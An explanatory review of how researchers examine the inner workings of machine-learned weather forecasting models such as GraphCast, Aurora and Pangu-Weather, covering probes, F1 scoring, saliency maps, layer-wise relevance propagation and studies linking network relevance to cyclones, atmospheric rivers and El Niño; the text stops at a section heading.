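# Interpretability of weather-forecasting neural networks: what they encode about cyclones, fronts, jets and teleconnections

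## How a forecasting network works and how its insides can be examined

Weather-forecasting neural networks learn to predict the state of the atmosphere from examples of past weather. In conventional numerical weather prediction, a supercomputer starts from an estimate of the present state and solves the equations for air, heat and moisture step by step. A neural network has none of those equations written into it. Instead, training adjusts its weights, which are millions of numbers, until its forecasts come close to what the atmosphere did. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, introduced the network that most of the later experiments examine. They reported that it beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

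That score doesn't show how the network produces its forecast. Interpretability researchers examine the network's internal numbers to see whether they represent the things meteorologists reason with, such as cyclones, fronts, jets and the distant effects of El Niño, and whether the forecast depends on those representations. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) describes three possibilities. The networks may only interpolate among past situations, they may implicitly solve the known equations, or they may have learned a new representation of the physics.

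Forecasting networks that work without equations still take in physics, but only through their training data. They mostly learn from reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Most leading systems are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. ERA5 provides hourly global data from 1940 onward at a spacing of 0.25°, about 25 km, on 37 pressure levels.

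### One six-hour step of GraphCast

To forecast the weather at 6 p.m., for example, GraphCast takes in two ERA5 states, from 6 a.m. and noon, each on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. In each state, every point has 227 weather values. Five describe the surface: temperature, two wind components, sea-level pressure and precipitation. The other 222 are six quantities at each of 37 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, three wind components, and geopotential, which gives the height of the pressure surface. The two states together supply 454 values per point. Sunlight, time of day and time of year add 15 more, and fixed geography (land or sea, terrain height, position) adds five, for a total of 474 inputs per point.

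The encoder moves the inputs onto a coarser mesh. Lam and colleagues build the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, by splitting each triangle into four, six times in total. This gives 40,962 nodes spread almost evenly over the globe, a little over 100 km apart. Small neural networks convert the inputs near each node into a list of 512 numbers. Together, these lists are the latent state, and each of the 512 positions is a channel.

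Next comes the processor, 16 layers with separate weights. In each layer every link between two nodes computes a message from the latent vectors at its ends, every node sums the messages that arrive, and a small network turns the sum into an increment. Beylich and colleagues write the update as

X̃ᵢ₊₁ = X̃ᵢ + Fᵢ(X̃ᵢ),

where X̃ᵢ is the latent state after i layers and Fᵢ is what the next layer adds. Because each layer adds to the state and does not replace it, information that the encoder wrote at the start can travel to the end untouched unless some layer cancels it. This becomes important when somebody finds a cyclone in layer 8 and wants to know what it is doing there.

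The mesh keeps the links from every stage of refinement, from those of the original icosahedron (about 7,000 km each) to those of the finest triangles, so a single layer can carry a message a third of the way from pole to pole. Nodes from the coarse stages are hubs, with more and longer links than their neighbours. Researchers later found features that follow the pattern of these hubs instead of the weather.

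Finally, the decoder maps the results back to the latitude-longitude grid. For each grid point, it uses the three mesh nodes at the corners of the surrounding triangle to produce 227 numbers, the predicted *changes* since noon. Adding these to the noon state gives the forecast for six o'clock. GraphCast then uses this forecast as its newest input and repeats the process. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one specialised chip.

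Training penalises only errors in the output weather fields, so none of the 512 channels has to represent a recognisable quantity such as wind shear. Beylich and colleagues point out that one layer may rotate the whole latent space and a later layer may undo the rotation, with no effect on the forecast. A single channel may also respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore study features, which are directions in latent space that combine many channels, and use sparse autoencoders to search for them automatically.

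Aurora, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights compared with GraphCast's 36.7 million, has the same three parts but moves information differently. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder that cuts the fields into square patches and compresses the pressure levels into three latent levels, plus one for the surface. The 48 processor layers use attention within local windows, so each position computes how heavily to draw on every other position in its window. The windows shift every other layer so that information can cross their borders, and the middle layers work at coarser resolution, which widens their reach. A signal from the tropical Pacific can therefore travel a long way in one GraphCast layer, but in Aurora it must pass through a series of windows. Aurora's attention also relies entirely on absolute position codes added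 by the encoder, according to *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), so place and weather may be hard to separate in its latent state.

### Where such models stand in operational forecasting

Forecasting centres now run networks of this kind every day alongside their physics-based models. ECMWF made its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System operational in February 2025 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a suite that uses Google DeepMind's framework, according to MeriTalk's *NOAA Moves Weather Prediction Supercomputing to Google Cloud*. By NOAA's figures, a 16-day forecast from its single-run model uses 0.3% of the computing of the conventional model (Jacobs, *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster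 forecasts with less computing power*). NOAA also combines 31 AI runs with 31 physics-based runs and uses the spread of the 62 to measure uncertainty, as Jacob Carley of the National Weather Service explains in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026).

ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade added machine-learned forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover (Qubit, *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően*, 2026). Google DeepMind released its WeatherNext cyclone model as open source in August 2026 and says it can give an extra day of warning (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026).

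The networks still depend on physical forecasting systems for their starting point. ERA5 appears about five days late, so operational runs start from the same initial data as ECMWF's physical model, as Keil and Arnold (2026) explain in *Introduction to AI Weather Models*. Data assimilation produces this initial state by merging new observations with a short physical forecast. ECMWF is also trying to do without data assimilation. In *From observations to forecasts* (2026), it describes bringing a system that forecasts directly from observations into real-time use.

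Interpretability has some practical importance because AI forecasts are weak on extreme weather. FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* calls AI prediction an early-stage technology that can be limited in extreme situations. There is some hope that a network can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data if it encodes something like a general concept of a hurricane, but much less if it has only memorized individual storms.

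### The weather structures in question

GraphCast's 227 variables include none of the structures that the experiments look for. Lam and colleagues had to run a separate tracking algorithm over the predicted pressure, wind and geopotential to get a hurricane's track. A physical model forecasts hurricanes well with no internal quantity that stands for "hurricane", and the network could in principle do the same.

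Most of the structures outside the tropics hang together through one relation. Air tends to accelerate from high pressure towards low, and the Earth's rotation deflects moving air (the Coriolis force), to the right in the northern hemisphere. In large-scale flow away from the equator and above the friction near the ground, the two forces almost cancel, and the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure. This is geostrophic balance. On a pressure surface it reads

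u = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y,  v = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x,

where u and v are the eastward and northward wind, Φ is the geopotential, and f = 2Ω sin φ depends on the Earth's rotation rate Ω and the latitude φ. At the equator f is zero and the relation fails. Elsewhere it makes pressure and wind nearly interchangeable: from a map of one, a meteorologist can compute a good estimate of the other. That gives researchers a test of whether a network's output is physically sensible, and it also causes trouble for several of the methods below.

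A jet stream is a narrow band of fast wind, usually westerly, near the top of the atmospheric layer where weather occurs. The mid-latitude jet lies above the zone where warm and cold air meet. It meanders north and south in Rossby waves, which are thousands of kilometres long and exist because f changes with latitude. An extratropical cyclone is a mid-latitude low-pressure system that draws its energy from the temperature contrast between air masses. A front is the narrow zone where two air masses of different temperatures meet, and it typically trails from an extratropical cyclone. Fronts can be narrower than the spacing of GraphCast's mesh, so a front's trace in the latent state may be only one or two nodes wide.

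Tropical cyclones, called hurricanes or typhoons depending on the ocean, have a different source of energy. They form over warm water, take their heat from evaporation and condensation, and have a warm core and no fronts. Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow corridors of moist air. According to Lam and colleagues, they carry most of the water vapour that moves poleward across the middle latitudes and produce 30–65% of annual precipitation on the US West Coast. Forecasters measure their strength by integrated vapour transport, the flow of water vapour summed over the depth of the atmosphere.

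A teleconnection is a statistical and dynamical link between the weather of distant regions. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, shifts tropical rainfall, which sets off Rossby waves that alter the winter weather of North America. These links matter more in longer forecasts, and ECMWF's experimental machine-learned forecasts now run to six weeks (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

### Presence: what a probe can read

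The claim that a network "has learned cyclones" may mean that its latent state contains information about cyclones, that certain parts of the input drove its forecast of a cyclone, or that it uses an internal representation of cyclones to make the forecast. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

To test for the presence of information, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads a known quantity from the latent state while the forecasting network stays fixed. For a continuous quantity such as wind speed, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the channels, ŷ = w·v + b, where v is the latent vector at a node and training chooses the weights w and the offset b. For a yes-or-no quantity a logistic probe squeezes the same sum into a probability:

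p = σ(w·v + b),  σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If w·v + b is large and positive, p is close to 1; if it is large and negative, p is close to 0. Researchers keep probes this simple because a large probe could learn to detect cyclones by itself from almost any description of the weather. Its success would then not show that the forecasting network represents cyclones.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, apply a still narrower probe to GraphCast, p = σ(aα + b), where α is the activation of a single feature. This tests whether the information is concentrated in one feature, which is a stronger claim than a probe on the whole vector can support, because that probe shows only whether the information is present in linear form.

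Rarity makes the training awkward. In their data the nodes without a tropical cyclone outnumber the nodes with one by about 10,000 to 1, and a probe that always answered "no" would be right 99.99% of the time. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore give the two classes equal total weight in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = −(1/2N₁) Σ log p − (1/2N₀) Σ log(1 − p).

The first sum runs over the N₁ cyclone nodes and the second over the N₀ other nodes, so one cyclone node counts as much as about 10,000 of the others.

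The same problem returns when they score the result, and here the usual remedy is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's active nodes that lie in a cyclone) and recall (the share of the cyclone's nodes that the feature covers). Liu and colleagues write it as an overlap of two areas:

F1 = 2|A ∩ M| / (|A| + |M|),

with A the set of nodes where the feature is active and M the set inside the labelled cyclone. Suppose a large cyclone covers 40 nodes, a feature fires on 60, and 25 of these coincide. Precision is 25/60, or 0.42. Recall is 25/40, or 0.63. F1 is 2 × 25 / (60 + 40) = 0.5.

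Plain accuracy is nearly useless in the same case. The feature has 35 false alarms and 15 misses, so it is wrong on 50 of 40,962 nodes and its accuracy is 99.88%. A feature that never fires is wrong only on the 40 cyclone nodes, so it scores higher, at 99.90%, even though its F1 is zero. Forty cyclone nodes is also more than usual, since a rate of one in 10,000 gives an average of about four on the whole globe at any time.

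Measuring accuracy separately for each class does not solve the problem either. A detector that is correct on 99% of cyclone nodes and 99% of other nodes still raises about 100 false alarms for every cyclone node it finds, so its F1 is about 0.02.

MacMillan and Ouellette's best single feature for tropical cyclones has an F1 of 0.48, close to the worked example, so it does overlap with the labelled cyclones but has many misses or false alarms. Their best single channel has an F1 of 0.01, which they describe as essentially random. That description is slightly too harsh if the score reflects the full 10,000-to-1 imbalance, since flagging every node on Earth would give about 0.0002. The channel is useless as a detector but may well carry some information about cyclones. A probe on all 512 channels together might still work even though single channels fail. F1 also depends on how large an outline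 the labellers drew around the cyclone and on what counts as "active", so scores from papers with different labels are only loosely comparable.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

A cyclone is already visible in GraphCast's input, which includes the pressure and wind at every grid point. A tracking algorithm could find the storm from those fields alone. If the encoder preserves them in almost any recoverable form, a probe may detect the cyclone before the network has done any forecasting.

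A probe may also succeed by reading information that the network doesn't use to make its forecast. For example, one direction in a latent vector, w, could mark cyclones perfectly while every later layer and the decoder respond only to directions at right angles to w. The probe would be perfectly accurate, but deleting the component along w would not change the forecast. Such unused information is quite possible in GraphCast because its layers add to a running state.

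It can also be unclear what a probe has found. MacMillan and Ouellette worry that a feature that fires mostly around hurricanes could just be applying a threshold to vorticity, the local spin of the air. Hurricane labels would not easily reveal the difference, because hurricanes have high vorticity. Similar ambiguities arise throughout the middle latitudes, where geostrophic balance links wind to the pressure gradient, so a probe for wind can do well by using the pressure gradient instead.

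An untrained network is a necessary control for the first of these problems. It has the same architecture and weather input but random weights, so anything researchers can read from it was not learned in training. MacMillan and Ouellette ran their sparse autoencoder on a randomly initialised GraphCast and still found features with daily and seasonal rhythms, because the atmosphere has those rhythms and random weights preserve them. Without this control, a daily cycle in the trained network would have looked like something it had learned. The trained network's features appeared more closely related to weather phenomena, while the random network's mainly marked particular regions of the globe, but this comparison was qualitative. A quantitative version would train the same probe on the same labels for both networks and report the difference in performance.

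Even a large gap would show only that training made the information easier to read. Because training keeps what reduces forecast error, this suggests that the network uses the information, but the evidence is indirect.

### Attribution and intervention

Attribution methods score how much each input location and variable contributed to one number in the forecast, such as the wind speed off Florida in six hours. The simplest score is the gradient ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output y changes when input xᵢ changes slightly. Other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, divide the output value among the inputs. Researchers usually plot the scores on a map, so a meteorologist can check whether the highlighted region makes physical sense.

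Such a map shows which input variables or regions influence a prediction, but Liu and colleagues argue that this does not reveal how the network organises physical information in its hidden states. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes around one weather situation. When two inputs carry almost the same information, as pressure and wind do under geostrophic balance, the map may highlight either one, so a blank area on the wind map is weak evidence that wind was irrelevant.

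To find out whether the network uses an internal feature, the researcher has to change it and watch the forecast. This is an intervention. In MacMillan and Ouellette's scheme the forecast runs normally up to a chosen layer, where they rescale one feature and let the remaining layers proceed. They carry over unchanged whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so their equations reduce to

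v_new = v + γ α d,

where d is the feature's direction, α its current activation, and γ the experimenter's dial. Setting γ to −1 removes the feature (ablation). Values between −1 and 0 weaken it, and positive values strengthen it. Where the feature is silent, α is zero and nothing changes, so a push on a cyclone feature acts only where the feature already fires.

If the forecast storm then weakens and strengthens with γ, the feature has a causal effect on the forecast, which a probe cannot establish. The meaning of that effect is still open to argument. A strong push may put the latent state somewhere that no real weather would, so the response may reveal little about how the network normally works; MacMillan and Ouellette's largest amplification produced a runaway, unphysical storm. Comparison with an equally large push in a random direction helps to show whether the effect is specific to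 the feature. A physically realistic output is also ambiguous evidence, because later layers may turn a disturbed state into something plausible whatever the disturbance was, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette leave open. Null results are even harder to interpret. If removing a feature changes nothing, the network may not use it, or may hold the same information elsewhere.

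## Attribution maps for networks that detect weather features

Meteorologists applied attribution methods to neural networks several years before GraphCast. Those networks were small and did one job each, and forecasters often criticised them as black boxes. *Making the Black Box More Transparent* (McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2019) collected methods for finding out what such networks had learned. One of its examples is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over a map to pick out local patterns. This network takes in a 32-by-32-point patch of radar data, with 12 variables at each point, and estimates the probability that a storm will produce a tornado within the next hour.

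The output of a single-purpose network has a known meaning. A network trained on outlines of cyclones has to compute something that separates cyclones from other weather. But it is unclear which inputs it uses to do so, and whether a meteorologist would use the same ones.

### Saliency and permutation importance

A saliency map plots the gradient at every grid point, here ∂p/∂x for the tornado probability p and each radar variable x.

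McGovern and colleagues warn that an input's saliency may not reflect its importance. Suppose strong rotation in a storm has already raised the predicted probability p to 0.99. A little more rotation would barely change p, so the saliency there would be close to zero even though the rotation decided the forecast.

Permutation importance ranks whole variables. The researcher shuffles one variable across the cases in the dataset, leaves the others unchanged, and measures how much worse the network performs. A large drop in skill means the network was relying on that variable. For a convolutional network, the researcher shuffles whole maps between dates, so the temperature field of 1 January 1970 may be paired with the humidity field of 5 April 2012.

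If shuffling a variable reduces skill only slightly, the variable may be unimportant, or another variable may carry the same information. For example, if one input is always exactly twice another, either can look unimportant. A multi-pass version reduces this problem by leaving the most important variable shuffled while testing the rest, then repeating the procedure. Shuffling also creates weather that cannot occur, such as winds that don't match the pressure field, so part of the lost skill may come from giving the network inputs unlike any in its training data.

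### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's score for one case and passes that amount backwards, layer by layer, until every input has a share. In the form that Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, used, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (ε + Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) ] Rⱼ,

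where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its link to neuron j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance that j has already received. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Each neuron therefore gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed.

Suppose two neurons feed one output that scores how cyclone-like a location is. The first responds to moist air, with activation 2 and weight 3, and contributes 6. The second responds to dry air, with activation 1 and weight −2, and contributes −2. The output is 4, and the rule gives

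R₁ = (6/4) × 4 = 6,  R₂ = (−2/4) × 4 = −2.

The two shares add up to the output. The moist air's share of 6 counted for a cyclone, and the dry air's share of −2 counted against it. In a deeper network, the same rule would then divide each share among the neurons of the layer below.

The gradient of this output is 3 for the first neuron and −2 for the second, whatever their activations. If the moisture activation doubles to 4, the gradient stays at 3 but the relevance rises to 12. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to an input, while LRP measures how much the input contributed in this case.

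Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, introduced LRP to the field with a different rule that ignores negative weights. Under this rule, the first neuron in the example receives (6/6) × 4 = 4 and the second receives nothing. The total is still correct, but the result omits the evidence against a cyclone. Toms and colleagues considered this acceptable for classification, where the aim is to see what supported the chosen class. They advised against it for regression, where an input can raise or lower a continuous output. This restriction matters for global models because weather forecasting is a regression task.

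*Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (2020) called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) the most informative visualisation method for meteorology. At the time, the team knew of no other group using it in the field.

### El Niño as a first test

Toms and colleagues tested LRP on a problem with a known answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons each to classify monthly maps of sea-surface temperature as El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña. The labels came from the Niño3.4 index, the average temperature anomaly in a box in the east-central tropical Pacific, and months with an index between −0.5 and 0.5 were left out. The network classified all 168 test months correctly. Averaged over 337 El Niño months, the relevance was mainly in the tropical Pacific, with some in the North Pacific, where temperatures tend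 to vary with El Niño.

Some El Niño events warm the eastern Pacific most, as in 1998, and others the central Pacific, as in 1987. In the maps for single months, the areas of high relevance shifted with the warming, and equally strong anomalies in the western Pacific that don't belong to El Niño received little relevance. Toms and colleagues also used backward optimisation, which starts from a blank map and alters it until the network's El Niño score is as high as possible. The result resembled an average El Niño, but because it is a single map, it cannot show the two types separately.

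A linear regression classified only 81.5% of the months correctly, so Toms and colleagues inferred that the network's nonlinearity was important. That inference is weak because the label is the sign of an average over a fixed box, and a linear average of the input over the same box should recover nearly all the labels. The regression probably did worse because it spread its weights over the whole globe.

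The second test was a real forecast, in which the network used maps of ocean temperature to predict whether a point near the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than normal over a 60-day period centred two months ahead. It was right 67% of the time. Relevance was again highest in the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, which earlier studies had identified as sources of predictability for that coast. At shorter lead times, relevance was highest in the North Pacific, while the regression still highlighted the tropics.

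This agreement with earlier research is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The test set has about 7,000 daily samples, but each is a 60-day average that overlaps almost completely with the next. Eighteen years contain only about 110 separate 60-day periods, so the 67% is uncertain by several percentage points. The averaged relevance map also covers only the correct forecasts.

### A network that outlines cyclones and atmospheric rivers

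Radke and colleagues applied LRP to networks that outline weather systems. Their dataset, ClimateNet, comes from a climate model's simulation of 1996 to 2013, not from reanalysis. Experts marked tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers on 219 simulated time steps. Several experts often marked the same time step, sometimes very differently, which gave 459 labelled maps in all. The networks were trained on the 398 maps from before 2011 and tested on the other 61.

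The main network, CGNet, takes four inputs at each point of a 768 by 1,152 grid: the total water vapour in the column of air, the sea-level pressure, and the eastward and northward winds at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1.5 km up. It assigns every point to one of three classes: tropical cyclone, atmospheric river or background. This task is called semantic segmentation. Radke and colleagues also trained a U-Net, a widely used segmentation network with a different design.

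They scored the outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the two outlines divided by the area that they cover together. It is related to F1 by

F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU).

CGNet's IoU averaged 38.1% over the two weather classes, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.55. This is modest, but disagreement among the experts limits how high any network could score.

LRP explains one output number at a time, but a segmentation network produces a whole map of them. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020), which used a network to estimate radar images from satellite data, explained one chosen output pixel at a time. Radke and colleagues wanted to explain a complete weather system. They could have run LRP for each of its grid points and added up the maps, but an atmospheric river often covers more than 5,000 points, which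 would take about eight minutes at a tenth of a second each. Instead, they kept the output scores of all the points in the system, set every other score to zero, and ran LRP once. This gives the same result as adding up the separate maps because the LRP rule is linear in the relevance.

For tropical cyclones, relevance peaked at the storm's centre, where water vapour was highest and pressure lowest. The circular wind pattern also contributed positively to detection. For atmospheric rivers, the maps highlighted a long band of moist air together with eastward winds. U-Net gave much the same maps, so these patterns don't depend on one architecture.

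The cyclone outlines were much larger than the relevant areas inside them. If the network had simply marked every point above some moisture threshold, the relevance should have filled the outline fairly evenly. Radke and colleagues suspected that the network was using a point's distance from the centre, and they examined two neighbouring points near the edge of an Atlantic cyclone. The network had assigned the southern point to the cyclone and the northern one to an atmospheric river. The same moisture peak counted strongly for the cyclone label at the southern point and strongly against the river label at the northern point, where a nearby band of moist air counted for the river.

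Some of the relevance made less sense. Winds blow in opposite directions on the two sides of any cyclone, and in CGNet this pattern counted as evidence for a tropical cyclone and against an atmospheric river. But atmospheric rivers often connect to mid-latitude cyclones, which have the same pattern, so a meteorologist would count a cyclone at the river's northern end as evidence for the river. The network seems to have learned one rule for both kinds of cyclone. The pressure field had only weak, noisy relevance for rivers, with no recognisable structure.

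In the same scene, a second atmospheric river over the Atlantic, which the expert had not marked, produced a mixture of positive and negative relevance. Radke and colleagues compare this mixture to a human analyst's uncertainty and argue that another expert might have outlined the river as the network did. Only one expert labeled that time step, so there is no way to tell whether the network made an error.

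If CGNet relies mainly on information in and around each weather system, as the maps suggest, it should still work when it receives only part of the globe. Radke and colleagues tested this by cutting out the regions that several national weather services use for their regional models. CGNet still found systems that lay wholly inside a region but often missed those that crossed the border. IoU was at most 5.6 percentage points lower for tropical cyclones, and 14.4 lower for the much longer atmospheric rivers, than when the network ran on the whole globe and its output was cropped. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone because it came from changing the input. It also eases the concern that the maps could have made the relevance look more local than it was, since the attribution method leaves out the blocks that CGNet uses to take in global context.

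### What happens to average values

LRP multiplies by the activation, so an input of exactly zero gets zero relevance. Radke and colleagues had normalised each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made average values zero, so average moisture could not appear on the map however much the network used it.

A network with one input, x, and output 3x + 5 shows why. The constant 5 is called a bias. When x = 0, the whole output of 5 comes from the bias, and x gets no relevance. If we add 10 to the input, so that x′ = x + 10, and change the bias to keep the output the same, the network becomes 3x′ − 25. For the same weather, x′ is 10 and the output is still 5, but the input's relevance is now 30.

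In the atmospheric-river results, Radke and colleagues noticed that relevance almost vanished for moisture near its global mean of 19.3 kg per square metre. There was no physical reason for this gap. They retrained CGNet twice, once with 10 added to every normalised input and once with inputs scaled between 0 and 1. The gap disappeared, and the average IoU hardly changed, at 37.8% and 37.7%.

They concluded that the network does use average moisture values. The one-input example is a reason for some caution, because moving the zero point can create relevance as well as reveal it. When 10 is added to the inputs, relevance is measured against imaginary air ten standard deviations drier, so almost any real value looks like a large contribution. The experiment does show that two networks that perform equally well can produce different maps just because their inputs were scaled differently.

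In the original maps, pressure seemed nearly irrelevant to detecting atmospheric rivers. After the shift, pressure was relevant at as many points as the other variables, and its relevance formed long structures along the rivers. Radke and colleagues took this as a sign that the network uses the shape of the pressure field, which LRP cannot show directly. But a network they trained on only moisture and the two wind variables scored slightly higher than the one that also had pressure. Both results may be right, because the winds already contain much of the information that pressure would add.

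They also trained CGNet on all 16 variables in the dataset and ranked them by relevance. Moisture came first for both kinds of system. For cyclones, near-surface humidity and the two winds followed. For atmospheric rivers, the eastward wind was relevant but the northward wind was not. Networks retrained on a few of the top variables lost little or no accuracy, so the ranking is useful for choosing inputs. However, the ranking was based on the same test data used to score the retrained networks, which may make the result look better than it is.

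### Benchmarks with a known answer

Radke and colleagues judged their maps mostly by whether they made physical sense. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, object to relying on this criterion. A network may use a strategy that no meteorologist would think of, and an attribution method may still produce a map that looks sensible. To test the methods, Mamalakis and colleagues needed a task whose correct attribution was known beforehand.

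They generated images of 65 by 65 pixels containing the outlines of circles and squares, and trained a convolutional network to decide which shape covered more pixels. For the answer "circles", every circle pixel should count in favour, every square pixel against, and every blank pixel not at all. The network trained on 450,000 images and classified slightly over 99% of the test images correctly. This high accuracy was essential because, if the network had learned the task badly, a map that departed from this pattern might have accurately shown the network's bad strategy.

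The test showed several methods failing for reasons built into their design.

| Method | How it scores an input | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output for a small change in the input | Measures sensitivity, not contribution; noisy in deep networks |
| Smooth gradient | Average gradient over copies of the input with added noise | Less noisy, but still measures sensitivity |
| Input × gradient | Input value times gradient | Always zero where the input is zero |
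| Integrated gradients | Average gradient along a path from a reference input, times the distance | Depends on the reference chosen; can be noisy |
| LRP, signed rule | Share of positive and negative contributions | Always zero where the input is zero |
| LRP, positive-only rule | Share of positive contributions | Cannot show evidence against |
| LRP, composite rule | Signed rule in the final layers, positive-only rule in the convolutional layers | Loses some of the evidence against |
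| LRP, composite with flat rule | As above, but shares relevance equally in the lowest layers | Cannot separate one input variable from another |

The noise comes from gradient shattering. In a deep network, the gradient can jump sharply between almost identical inputs, so neighbouring pixels get unrelated scores. The positive-only rule avoids much of this and produces smooth maps, but they can be less faithful than the noisy ones. The rule cannot give the right answer in the circles-and-squares test, for example, because the squares should get negative scores.

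No method met every criterion. According to Radke and colleagues, Mamalakis and colleagues recommended the two composite rules. Radke and colleagues could not use either, because CGNet lacks the final layers that a composite rule needs and because they wanted to compare input variables. They settled for the signed rule, although it ignores inputs equal to zero.

Mamalakis and colleagues then turned to real weather patterns, cutting each ClimateNet map into six pieces and training a network to classify each piece as having no atmospheric river, one, or more than one. The network was right only 62% of the time, and there is no known answer to compare the attribution maps with. The task can show whether the same weaknesses appear in meteorological data, but not which attribution map is correct.

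The synthetic answer describes the task, but the network might solve the task in another way, for instance by picking out corners and curves and ignoring the straight edges between them. A perfectly faithful map of that strategy would score lower. This is a small concern with 99% accuracy on such a simple task, but it would grow with a more complicated benchmark.

### Heavy rain in Western Norway

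In *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones*, a June 2026 preprint, Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski studied real weather with a well-understood cause. Heavy rain in Western Norway mostly arrives with cyclones that cross the North Atlantic and push moist air up against the mountains. A network that predicts the rain for the right reason should therefore give high relevance to those cyclones.

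A small convolutional network trained on ERA5 maps of sea-level pressure and 850 hPa wind estimates the probability of heavy rain (a regional average above 23.2 mm in a day) for the same day and each of the next six. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.60 for the same day, 0.15 three days ahead and 0.11 six days ahead. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that always gives the long-term frequency of heavy-rain days would score 0.05.

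For each of 840 heavy-rain days, they computed seven LRP maps, one per lead time, using a composite of the positive-only and signed rules. They joined neighbouring pixels of high relevance into patches and compared these with an independent catalogue of cyclone tracks. A patch counted as a match if any part of it lay within 500 km of a cyclone's centre. When several patches matched, they took the strongest.

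| Days before the rain | Predictions matched to a cyclone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 34% |

A physically sensible network should show some decline, since many of the cyclones don't yet exist four days earlier. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues traced the same-day cyclones backwards, and the number that already existed fell similarly with lead time. The matched cyclones were also where they should be, with most just off Norway on the day of the rain and most further west, over the eastern Atlantic, one or two days earlier. They were deeper than usual, with a median central pressure of 969 hPa, compared with 997 hPa for all the lows in the catalogue.

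Within a cyclone, the pressure relevance peaked at the centre and the wind relevance about 500 km from it, ahead of the storm and to its right, where a cold front often brings the strongest winds. This is indirect evidence about fronts, because the catalogue contained only cyclones. Radke and colleagues list several networks trained to draw fronts, and *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* reports relevance along the fronts of the Great Storm of 1987 in a much larger model.

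Some patches would match a cyclone by chance. The catalogue has about 17 lows a day in the region. Circles of 500 km around them would cover roughly 6% of the map if they didn't overlap, and a larger share of the storm track. Patches also have some width, which makes a match easier. Chance cannot plausibly explain the 93% match rate, but it could account for part of the 30–37% at long lead times, when the network has little skill anyway.

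LRP may also favour deep cyclones regardless of what the network has learned, because it tends to give more relevance to larger inputs, and deep cyclones have the largest pressure and wind anomalies. An untrained network with the same architecture might therefore highlight some of the same storms, so running one would be a useful control. But input size alone would not explain why matches with cyclones in the Pacific were negligible, although the network received the weather there too, or why the matched cyclones moved upstream as the lead time grew.

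The study's design also favoured cyclones, as Guillaume-Castel and colleagues acknowledge. The network's inputs did not include moisture, so it could not use an atmospheric river directly. They analysed days with heavy rain but not false alarms, which might have shown the network reacting to the wrong storms. They describe the result as a statistical alignment between relevance and cyclones, not as proof that the cyclones caused the prediction. Removing a cyclone from the input and rerunning the network would test causation more directly.

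Integrated gradients gave similar large-scale patterns in this network but much noisier maps. This agreement makes the cyclone result more credible, but it offers less support for details as fine as a front. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues propose the same storm-by-storm check for global forecasting models. They expect this to need a different attribution method, possibly a gradient-based one, because LRP requires a suitable rule for every type of layer and doesn't work with all architectures.

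## Changing the starting weather to see what a global model has learned

A global forecasting network accepts any starting weather, including weather that could never occur. A researcher can add a storm to the input or remove moisture from the air, then run the forecast and compare the result with atmospheric theory. This tests causes more directly than a relevance map does, and it doesn't require access to the latent state.

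*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) describes four such experiments on Pangu-Weather, a transformer model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The model consists of four separately trained networks with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

The researchers expected Pangu-Weather to fail, with any local disturbance immediately producing a global response. A real disturbance spreads only as fast as the winds and waves that carry it, but nothing in the model's training stops a change over Japan from affecting Brazil within a single step.

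### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

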